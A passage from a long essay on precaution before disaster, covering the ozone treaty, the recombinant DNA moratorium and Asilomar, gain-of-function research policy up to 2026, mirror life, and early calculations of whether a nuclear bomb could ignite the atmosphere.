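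Liability is a weaker explanation, because lawsuits were a less immediate threat than losing customers. American companies are easier to sue than European ones, and a firm accused of causing cancer has reason to worry. But a patient with skin cancer would have struggled to show that CFCs were responsible, let alone one company's CFCs, when nobody had yet measured any ozone loss.

A comparison between two places cannot separate influences that occurred together, and Mexico complicates this one further. Its aerosol industry switched with government support because the alternatives cost so much less, which suggests that a lower price can be enough when an industry is willing to switch. If the alternatives were also cheaper in Europe, price was not enough there. At most, the comparison supports the conclusion that an available substitute made early caution possible, and that boycotts and a defecting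 competitor made American companies use the substitute.

Refrigeration is consistent with this. In the 1970s there was no comparably cheap and familiar replacement for CFCs in refrigerators, consumers could not easily give up their refrigerators, and no government that had banned the sprays imposed a similar ban on refrigerants. Yet chemists developed and tested a refrigerant without chlorine, HFC-134a, during that decade, and companies began to produce it commercially only after the 1987 treaty gave them a market.

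### The readings that nobody reported

In the Antarctic spring of 1981, Japanese, British and other research stations recorded about 20 per cent less ozone than usual. According to Andersen and colleagues, none of the scientists published the result that year or asked scientists at other stations whether they had seen the same thing. The stations recorded low levels again in 1982, and so did a satellite. Japanese scientists published the first report in 1984, but they did not recognise how important the finding was or tell policymakers.

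These readings were early signs of ozone loss, but the scientists had good reasons to hesitate. Antarctic ozone varies with the weather, and a single low reading may mean that an instrument is faulty. Molina and Rowland's theory had identified the right chemicals, but it gave no reason to expect a sudden loss over the South Pole, where the damage first became obvious. So the researchers most involved in the policy debate were not watching the Antarctic data closely.

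The theory had left out reactions on clouds. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air that becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring. The danger from CFCs therefore appeared decades earlier than scientists had expected, through a process that nobody had described in 1974.

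### From Vienna to Montreal

International negotiations had begun before anyone outside the stations knew of these readings. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, while the EC preferred a limit on production capacity. They could not agree, as each side was asking the other to adopt a measure it already had at home.

The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, concluded in March 1985, required no reductions. Governments promised to cooperate on research, share information and adopt suitable policies. The convention named CFCs only in an annex, among many substances "thought to have the potential" to change the ozone layer. But it set up a framework for a stricter agreement.

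Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported two months later that Antarctic ozone had fallen sharply every spring since at least 1981. They blamed CFCs but had no proof. NASA's satellite pictures soon made the "ozone hole" famous. Over the next two years WMO published a three-volume scientific assessment, American producers dropped their opposition to international limits, and campaigners named the companies that emitted the most CFCs.

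About two dozen countries and the EC signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to cut production and imports of certain CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998. They also agreed to freeze halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, in 1992.

Scientists confirmed the cause of the hole only afterwards. That August and September, research aircraft had flown from southern Chile into the polar vortex and measured high levels of chlorine monoxide (ClO) where ozone was low. The team announced its first findings two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that human-made chlorine was mainly responsible and that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere.

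Early that month, DuPont's chairman had told American senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. Within days of the panel's report, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. This fulfilled a promise it had made thirteen years earlier, when it said what evidence would persuade it to stop.

### How much the hole mattered

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the Antarctic ozone hole had little influence on the Montreal Protocol. In 1987 scientists still had several rival explanations for the hole, including natural movements of air. Their atmospheric models had not predicted it, so it gave them reason to doubt the models as well as to suspect CFCs. Negotiators therefore agreed to leave it aside and worked from forecasts of gradual global ozone loss. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) also gives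 the hole a limited role and puts more weight on the scientific assessment and the diplomacy that followed.

Karen Litfin disagreed in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), arguing that the hole was on negotiators' minds even though the official forecasts excluded it. It had shown that the atmosphere could change suddenly in ways no model had predicted, which made it much harder to argue that governments could safely wait for better models. On this view, the hole changed how much caution seemed reasonable, although nobody could cite it as proof.

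Benedick had first-hand knowledge, but he also had an interest in presenting his treaty as an act of foresight. Litfin's explanation is hard to test, because an influence that everyone has agreed not to mention leaves few records. The timing partly supports her. In March 1985, when governments knew only the theory, they agreed to do research. After the hole was reported, they agreed to halve production, and in June 1990, after scientists had confirmed the cause, governments agreed to end production altogether. But the scientific assessment and the American industry's change of position also came between Vienna and Montreal, and it is unclear whether the hole contributed to the industry's change.

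Whether the Montreal Protocol counts as caution before disaster depends partly on which harm is meant. By September 1987 nobody had shown that CFCs had caused any skin cancer or crop damage, and the ozone loss was over a nearly uninhabited continent. In that sense the signatories acted early. But people had feared the loss of ozone itself, and by then a large loss had been widely reported. The Protocol seems best described as a response to a dramatic warning sign whose cause was unproven. Such a response is rarer than learning from a disaster and easier than acting on calculations alone. The aerosol bans are a purer example of caution, although they required less.

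Farman (1990), in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, wrote that an end to the problem was in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement". He thought governments had recognised how serious the problem was only in March 1989, when ministers in Brussels accepted a complete phase-out.

Willi and colleagues estimated what earlier action could have achieved. In their scenario, the world starts replacing CFCs in 1975 with substitutes and practices that were feasible then or soon after, including a 97 per cent cut in the use of CFCs as propellants. The ozone hole would have been smaller and the recovery earlier. They acknowledge that the scenario benefits from hindsight. Nobody in the 1970s could credibly estimate the cost of a full phase-out, because nobody knew what most of the replacements would be. They argue that waiting had risks too, without calling the actual delay unreasonable.

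### A treaty that could be tightened

The original Protocol was too weak to solve the problem, because halving production of CFCs would only have slowed the rise in their concentrations. If a gas has an average lifetime of *τ* years and its emissions have long grown at a rate *g*, holding its concentration steady requires emissions to fall to 1/(1 + *gτ*) of their current level. With growth of 5 per cent a year, a gas with a lifetime of 102 years needs a cut of about 84 per cent, and one with a lifetime of 52 years needs a cut of about 72 per cent.

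But the negotiators had arranged for the rules to change. In 1988 Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, set up panels on the science, environmental effects, technology and economics of ozone depletion. Governments could not censor the panels' findings. The technology panel included experts from industry and the armed forces, particularly from organisations that had promised to give up the chemicals. This selection favoured people who thought a phase-out was possible, but these experts also knew the equipment and would have to make the replacements work.

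Companies often found substitutes faster than they had predicted. In 1987 an expert team convened by the EPA estimated that replacement chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. That would add at most about $1.40 to the cost of a refrigerator containing 200 grams, though redesigning the refrigerator would cost more. In January 1988, after a year's research in anticipation of the treaty, the telephone company AT&T announced a cleaning fluid made from plant extracts that could replace half the use of one major CFC solvent within a year. The prospect of a rule had helped to produce substitutes, whereas the earlier aerosol bans had been easy because substitutes were already available.

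With the experts' advice, governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. By 2016 they had amended the Protocol five times to cover more substances and had sped up its schedules six times. Some later changes dealt with CFC substitutes. The first substitutes included hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still destroy some ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not contain chlorine but are strong greenhouse gases.

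Two other features persuaded countries to join. Members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out could lose suppliers and customers. This was a serious threat because nearly all the main producers had signed. In 1990 governments also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs of complying for poorer countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person. The Protocol had 107 members by April 1993 and every member state of the United Nations by 2009. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund's next three years, including $335 million in unspent money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

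### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. With current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the official 2022 assessment, cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the next assessment is out and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

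Individual years are weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, with a peak ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring and covered an average of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. A NASA scientist estimated that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

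The main doubt about the schedule comes from the Protocol's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of this material would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that actual emissions differ sharply from that assumption. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that these emissions, together with space debris, could postpone full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

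## Genetic engineering and gain-of-function research

In July 1974, eleven American scientists published a warning about their own work with *recombinant DNA*, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, although nobody was known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA.

The worry dated from 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and the bacterium belonged to a species that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called Berg to ask what would happen if the combination escaped. Berg could not rule out harm and set the experiment aside. By 1973 a simpler technique allowed many more laboratories to make such combinations, and scientists at a conference that summer wrote to the National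 Academy of Sciences about the danger. The academy's president referred the problem to Berg, who brought seven scientists together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The result was a short letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which *Science* printed on 26 July. Its signatories asked scientists to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that used DNA from animal viruses. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year to decide what should follow. They conceded that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile research. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes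 the halt as "universally observed" and as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

### Why the halt held

The 1974 halt was easy to keep in several respects. Only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments, and most of them depended on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or a similar public funder abroad, so a scientist who ignored the letter risked losing the next grant. The signatories included the people who had invented the methods and stood to gain most from using them. One of them, Stanley Cohen, sent his materials only to colleagues who promised to avoid the riskier combinations. The halt covered a few types of experiment and was due for review at a meeting seven months later, so a laboratory that complied gave up less than a year's work on part of its programme, as did its rivals.

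The 1974 halt also came before anyone was selling products made with the technique. Investors founded Genentech, the first major company based on it, in 1976. The following year, a university group in San Francisco that was racing to isolate the gene for insulin used a biological material that NIH had not yet certified. The group destroyed what it had made and started again. The 1974 halt never faced commercial competition, and this one breach doesn't prove that such competition would have broken it.

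The promised meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with some lawyers and journalists. They disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the halt. Joshua Lederberg, whose fear of contaminating the Moon had helped to start planetary protection, worried that provisional advice would become law. In an evening session, the lawyers explained that scientists and their universities could be liable if someone was hurt. According to accounts of the meeting, this made the audience more willing to accept rules.

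The organisers' statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), concluded that most recombinant DNA work should resume with safeguards, but that a few experiments were too dangerous for any existing facility. Its main idea was to match the strictness of containment to the estimated risk. The participants had no measurements of that risk, but they could rank experiments by how dangerous they seemed, which was enough to write rules.

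### Containment levels

In June 1976, NIH issued guidelines for genetic engineering that set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary, tidy laboratory (P1) to a sealed one with filtered air and airlocks (P4). They also set three levels of biological containment, which used bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. At the middle level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the added DNA under conditions that imitated the outside world. A spill of ten billion of these bacteria might still release about a hundred that could survive, so the guidelines required physical containment as well.

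The two kinds of containment could partly replace each other. Work with a mixture of DNA fragments from primates, for example, required either the strictest building with the middle grade of weakened bacterium, or the second-strictest building with the weakest bacterium. DNA from birds or fish needed less containment because NIH's advisers thought it was less likely to contain something that could infect people. This was a guess, whereas one laboratory could measure a weakened bacterium's survival rate and another could check it. NIH also banned a few experiments, including any deliberate release into the environment.

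Today's *biosafety levels* developed from these physical levels. American health agencies set them out in a manual in 1984, and they apply to natural microbes as well as altered ones. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 2 is for those that cause disease but seldom spread through the air in a laboratory. Level 3 is for those that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, and level 4 is for the most lethal, often with no vaccine or treatment. Each level sets requirements for equipment, building design and conduct, and staff must meet all of them. AI companies later borrowed the scheme for their safety frameworks.

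NIH based its guidelines partly on experience with known germs, which it used as a substitute for experience with organisms that did not yet exist. Microbiologists had been catching diseases from their own cultures for decades, and the microbiologist Robert Pike published an analysis of 3,921 such infections in the year the guidelines appeared. Work with known germs had shown which cabinets, filters and habits kept people safe. It was a good guide to how microbes get out of a laboratory, but a much weaker guide to what an altered organism would do once outside.

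### Relaxing the rules

At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease reviewed the evidence and concluded that the standard laboratory bacterium was very unlikely to become an epidemic strain, whatever DNA scientists put in it. NIH also funded a direct test in a maximum-containment laboratory, which found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH loosened the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only the lowest level of containment or were exempt.

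The historian Susan Wright disputes the usual account of this as science correcting itself. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), she argues that the Falmouth conclusion applied to one weakened bacterium and that advocates stretched it to cover the whole field. She also attributes much of the relaxation to commercial competition and to scientists' fear of legislation after members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977.

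Both explanations can be true. Many people wanted looser rules, and the evidence they cited was real but narrower than they made it sound. Researchers still ran the tests before the largest relaxations, which compares well with NASA's 2026 directive on Mars. In the five decades since, nobody has reported an epidemic of the kind the letter's signatories feared. For the experiments scientists actually did, the warning looks like a false alarm that did fairly little harm, delaying some research on cancer viruses by a few years.

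As a result, American rules on altered organisms, whose dangers were hypothetical, became in some respects tighter than the rules on natural germs that were already killing people, and they have remained so. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to replace the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk work. NIH's comparison of the two (2026) shows that the new policy would cover unaltered microbes that cause human disease and require institutions to report every incident at the two highest biosafety levels, including possible exposures.

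### Who set the question

Asilomar's organisers limited the agenda to accidental harm, leaving out biological weapons, the genetic alteration of human beings, and who would own the results. Nearly all the participants were scientists, mostly molecular biologists who wanted to use the technique. The technicians and neighbours who would share the risk had no representatives. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the halt.

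A narrow agenda helped the participants finish. In four days they could rank experiments by risk, but they could not have settled the ethics of altering people, and a broader meeting might have produced no rules at all. Speed does not justify leaving out the people at risk, however, and events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that including them was practical. In July 1976 the city council halted the higher-containment work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, most of them without scientific training, to study it. After listening to both sides for months, the panel recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions, and the council agreed in February 1977. Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the panel, later wrote *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), a history of the recombinant DNA controversy.

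Because the rules covered only how to do an experiment safely, nobody had a settled procedure for deciding whether an experiment was worth doing or whether its results were safe to publish. Both questions came up in 2011.

### The influenza dispute of 2011–12

*Gain-of-function research* here means work that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Biologists also use the term for many harmless experiments, which has confused the debate. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. The natural virus rarely spreads from person to person. It had killed roughly 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections, although mild cases probably went uncounted.

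An American advisory board recommended in December 2011 that journals publish the work without the details needed to repeat it. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt. The board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised papers, and both groups published in full. The halt lasted until January 2013, and a month later the US government issued new rules, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

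Like the first moratorium, this second one involved few laboratories with overlapping funders, and the people who started it also ended it. But Berg had stopped before doing his experiment, whereas the influenza researchers stopped after theirs had worked. Their announcement presented the halt mainly as time to explain the benefits of the research and discuss how to continue it. The second moratorium is weaker evidence of caution before harm, although a year's delay was a real setback for scientists in a competitive field.

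Supporters argue that the experiments show which mutations to look for, so that health officials who find them in wild birds or farm animals can prepare a vaccine early. They say the experiments also showed that H5N1 could in principle adapt to mammals, which some virologists had doubted. Critics reply that a mutation may have a different effect in a different strain, that surveillance is too patchy for officials to use such a list well, and that safer methods could supply most of the same information. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, became the best-known critic. He accepted that a little of the information might be unavailable any other way, but did not think it was worth the risk of starting a pandemic.

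### Escapes and the 2014 funding pause

Nobody had caught an engineered pandemic virus, so the critics cited escapes of natural ones as evidence. In 1977 an influenza strain reappeared that was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, and many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The following year a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox in a building with a smallpox laboratory and died. In 2003 and 2004, after health workers had contained the SARS epidemic, laboratory staff in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught the virus. The Beijing infections spread outside the laboratory and killed one researcher's mother.

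Three incidents at American government laboratories in 2014 changed policy more than these older escapes did. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead to laboratories with weaker containment, possibly exposing dozens of colleagues. Workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The CDC also disclosed that it had sent out samples of a mild influenza virus contaminated with H5N1. Nobody fell ill, but unlike the near misses that airlines ignored, these incidents embarrassed the agencies that wrote the safety rules, and newspapers reported them within weeks of one another.

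In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Officials cited the recent incidents, though none had involved this kind of experiment. The pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, was right when she told senators that American policy up to 2024 had been "evolving in real-time as new threats emerge" (Wolinetz 2024).

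### Why the risk estimates differ so much

In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of the danger. Official records showed four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years of high-containment work in the United States, or roughly 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory. In published models, the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak of a transmissible influenza virus was between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a yearly risk of a pandemic between about 0.01 and 0.1 per cent per laboratory. The pandemic might kill between 20 million and 1.4 billion people, depending on how lethal the virus remained. The average toll was therefore between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that a laboratory did such work.

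Fouchier replied in 2015 with an estimate that an infection from his own laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, one pandemic in 10,000 years, is more than three million times higher.

Much of the disagreement was about which laboratories to compare. Lipsitch and Inglesby used an average over many laboratories, while Fouchier reduced the average to allow for his extra equipment, vaccinated staff and plans to treat and isolate anyone exposed. Better precautions justify a lower estimate, but multiplying the reductions together assumes that the precautions fail independently. If a laboratory has four independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 times, all four fail together once in 100 million times. But if somebody mistakes a live sample for a dead one and carries it out of the building once in 10,000 times, that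 mistake bypasses all four safeguards, and the total risk is close to one in 10,000 however good they are.

Two of the three incidents in 2014 were of this type, because the staff were wrong about what was in the tube. They are a strong reason to distrust an estimate as low as Fouchier's. They are weaker evidence that Lipsitch and Inglesby's average applies to a laboratory with better equipment and training, and four infections are a small number from which to forecast pandemics.

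Better data would narrow the gap, but no country publishes a complete count of laboratory accidents along with the hours worked. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy NIH hired to assess the risks and benefits, reported in 2016 that too little was known about how often laboratory workers make mistakes. It mostly compared the risk of altered viruses with that of natural ones and avoided stating how likely a pandemic was. NIH's proposed reporting rules would improve the count of accidents but not of hours worked.

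### From review to prohibition

NIH ended the pause in December 2017, when its parent department adopted a framework for reviewing research that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. A committee would judge whether a project's benefits justified its risks before the government funded it. By 2021 the committee, which worked in private, had reviewed only three projects, because the funding agency first screened proposals and sent the committee only those it decided met the definition. NIH officials had decided that a grant supporting work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, did not need the committee's review.

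COVID-19 then appeared in Wuhan, and scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or from a laboratory. The suspicion of a laboratory origin was enough to change the politics, and the argument over risky research grew sharper as politicians took up the question (Zimmer and Mueller 2024). The pandemic also showed that officials had defined dangerous pathogens too narrowly. They had concentrated on germs that kill a large share of the people they infect, but COVID-19 killed millions because it spreads so easily, even though it kills only a small share. By 2022, the government's advisers were proposing to extend reviews to such pathogens, which makes sense wherever the virus came from (Zimmer and Mueller 2022).

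In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy that combined the review of potential pandemic pathogens with an older system for research that someone could misuse as a weapon. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to COVID-19 and to concern about the American-funded work in Wuhan, and notes that the final rules were narrower than an earlier proposal. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the public would learn little about which risky projects the government was funding.

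The policy never took effect. Universities had a year to prepare and were due to start following it on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). At the signing, he implied that such research might have caused the pandemic (Axios, *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research*, 2025).

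The new policy was more than ten months late. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on it, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing the deadline. For over a year, scientists worked under a suspension without settled rules on what it covered. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in September 2026 that forty projects had stopped, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

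The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and that either aim at one of seven outcomes or carry a substantial risk of one. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it to resist treatment or immunity, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct one. Research that merely might have such an outcome goes to a new independent board, which must decide whether the ban applies. Scientists have to certify their own proposals in writing. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report banned work can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

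This shifts much of the burden of proof to the researcher. Officials picked out the few dangerous proposals under the 2017 framework, whereas a scientist near the boundary must now satisfy a board that the work is on the right side of it. The boundary is unclear because the policy opens by stating that the worst research should not happen "in any circumstance", but under a footnote to the definition, reviewers must weigh the benefits for vaccines and treatments against the harm. Two competent boards could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same proposal.

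That uncertainty worries even people who wanted a tighter system. Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. Whatever its purpose, it could plausibly have that effect, because a scientist who can lose five years of funding over a misjudgement has good reason to choose another subject.

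NIH's director says the ban is necessary to protect American lives (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). The American Society for Microbiology replies that stopping some of this work will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, and that the government should pay for safer buildings and better training instead (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Sunstein's complaint about precaution applies here, because either doing the research or not doing it could lead to a pandemic. But the two risks may not be equal. A natural pandemic will come eventually, but these experiments would have to produce a fairly specific discovery to prevent or shorten one, whereas a single escape could start one. That seems a good reason to stop the few most dangerous experiments,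 but a poor reason to delay tuberculosis research.

Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance under one part of the policy and until 16 January 2027 under another. The suspension continues until the guidance and the review board are in place. The ban covers only federally funded work, but universities that receive federal money must also report similar work that others fund. Regulating private research would need further legal authority, and an interagency group is to consider how to do it.

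The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 brought the subject political attention that two decades of laboratory escapes had not. It also tied the rules to a partisan argument that may never be settled. Institutions prepared for the 2024 policy and then had to abandon it, and the next administration may not keep the 2026 one. Lasting caution would probably be easier to build on the 2014 incidents, whose causes are undisputed.

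### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. No mirror organism exists, and nothing like one has ever escaped. Mirror life cannot evolve from ordinary life, but scientists might one day build it.

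Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria, recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium or be unable to attack it. The bacterium could then infect people, animals and plants, or spread through soil and sea with few natural enemies. Most antibiotics would probably not work either, and even if one did, nobody could treat every wild species, as WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) points out.

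Scientists published a warning about mirror cells in 1992, but it had little effect for three decades. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project to design and safely deploy mirror cells, and that Chinese and European funders supported related work. Nobody had carried out a thorough risk assessment because the danger seemed too remote to justify one, while the technical challenge attracted money.

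In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published an analysis in *Science* alongside a long technical report. Some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". This is the strong form of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build one. They did not exempt organisms with built-in safety features, so they rejected the solution scientists had adopted at Asilomar.

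Several signatories, writing in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, described themselves as passionate defenders of free research who seldom call for a ban. Giving up one's own goal is better evidence of sincere caution than a statement about other people's work. However, giving up mirror bacteria meant losing little. WHO sees few benefits in them beyond satisfying curiosity, since chemists can already make useful mirror molecules without them, and the signatories wanted research on those molecules to continue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria therefore come close to meeting Gardiner's condition that people care little about the benefits they forgo.

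The evidence is also thinner than in the other cases. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work. It is less certain that immune systems would miss a mirror bacterium, partly because some of the sugars they use to tell harmful cells from harmless ones already vary in handedness between species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, told Ireland that whether they would miss it should not be hard to check with a laboratory and some funding. The centre's proposed experiments would not require technologies that bring mirror life closer. Such tests would make the burden of proof fair, because without them the only way to show that mirror life was safe would be to create it.

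Institutions responded quickly by the standards of this subject, at first mostly with statements. In February 2025, participants at a conference for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed an appeal against creating mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. Several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life, while Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research with potential for misuse. A brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, quoted by United Nations University, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* reports that the organisers of an October 2025 workshop in Washington put public engagement and past scientific controversies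 on the programme. That choice of topics suggests that some people had taken the criticism of Asilomar seriously.

The firmest step so far is the American policy of July 2026, which includes the creation of mirror organisms among its banned outcomes. The ban takes up one footnote, in a document that exists because of the argument over COVID-19. Without that argument, the United States might well have had no federal ban on funding mirror life by the end of 2026. According to Huxiu, no government had outlawed the research itself by September.

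Scientists have found it much harder to agree on the steps that lead towards a mirror cell. The main dispute concerns the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. It could make mirror drugs cheaper to produce, but would also remove one of the largest obstacles to building a mirror bacterium. Some scientists think nobody should make one. Fady would prefer that nobody did, but could accept it if its makers never put it into a cell. Forgoing the mirror ribosome would require researchers and drug companies to give up something they want, and no funder's pledge or government rule has yet settled whether they should.

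In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) estimates that the creation of mirror life is 10 to 30 years away, which leaves time to decide. Many of the people consulted by Sana Zakaria of the research organisation RAND Europe thought it was too early to act. She asked what signs would show them that it no longer was.

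## Physicists' calculations before untested experiments

Nobody can yet calculate how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be, but physicists have sometimes known the relevant laws well enough to work out beforehand whether an experiment could end in catastrophe. They did so before the first atomic bomb and before two large particle colliders. Each time the result favoured going ahead, so the main question is how much to trust such results.

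### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss atomic bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, hoped to use the heat of a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, to make light nuclei fuse. He asked whether the same heat might fuse the nitrogen in the air and set off a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere.

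In a 1991 interview, reproduced in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe described what followed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to visit his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates Oppenheimer's trip to July 1943. Bethe's earlier date is more likely, since *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) reports that Oppenheimer wrote a summary of the Berkeley meeting in August 1942. The worry therefore arose almost three years before anyone had a bomb to test.

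Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report of August 1946. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. The air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei collide and react. It loses energy mostly through radiation that electrons give off as they fly past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes from the heated region.

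When the three physicists did not know a quantity, they chose a value that made ignition look more likely. For example, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists assumed that any two that collided with enough energy would react. Even then, they found that "energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

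Konopinski and his colleagues found it disquieting that the margin shrank at extreme temperatures. But reaching those temperatures would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and in such a large fireball the radiation would hit electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) notes that the report ended with a caveat about a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. Konopinski and his colleagues wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

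The report came thirteen months after Trinity, the first bomb test, so it cannot show that anyone checked before the test. Bethe's work in 1942 is better evidence, and Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier paper in 1943.

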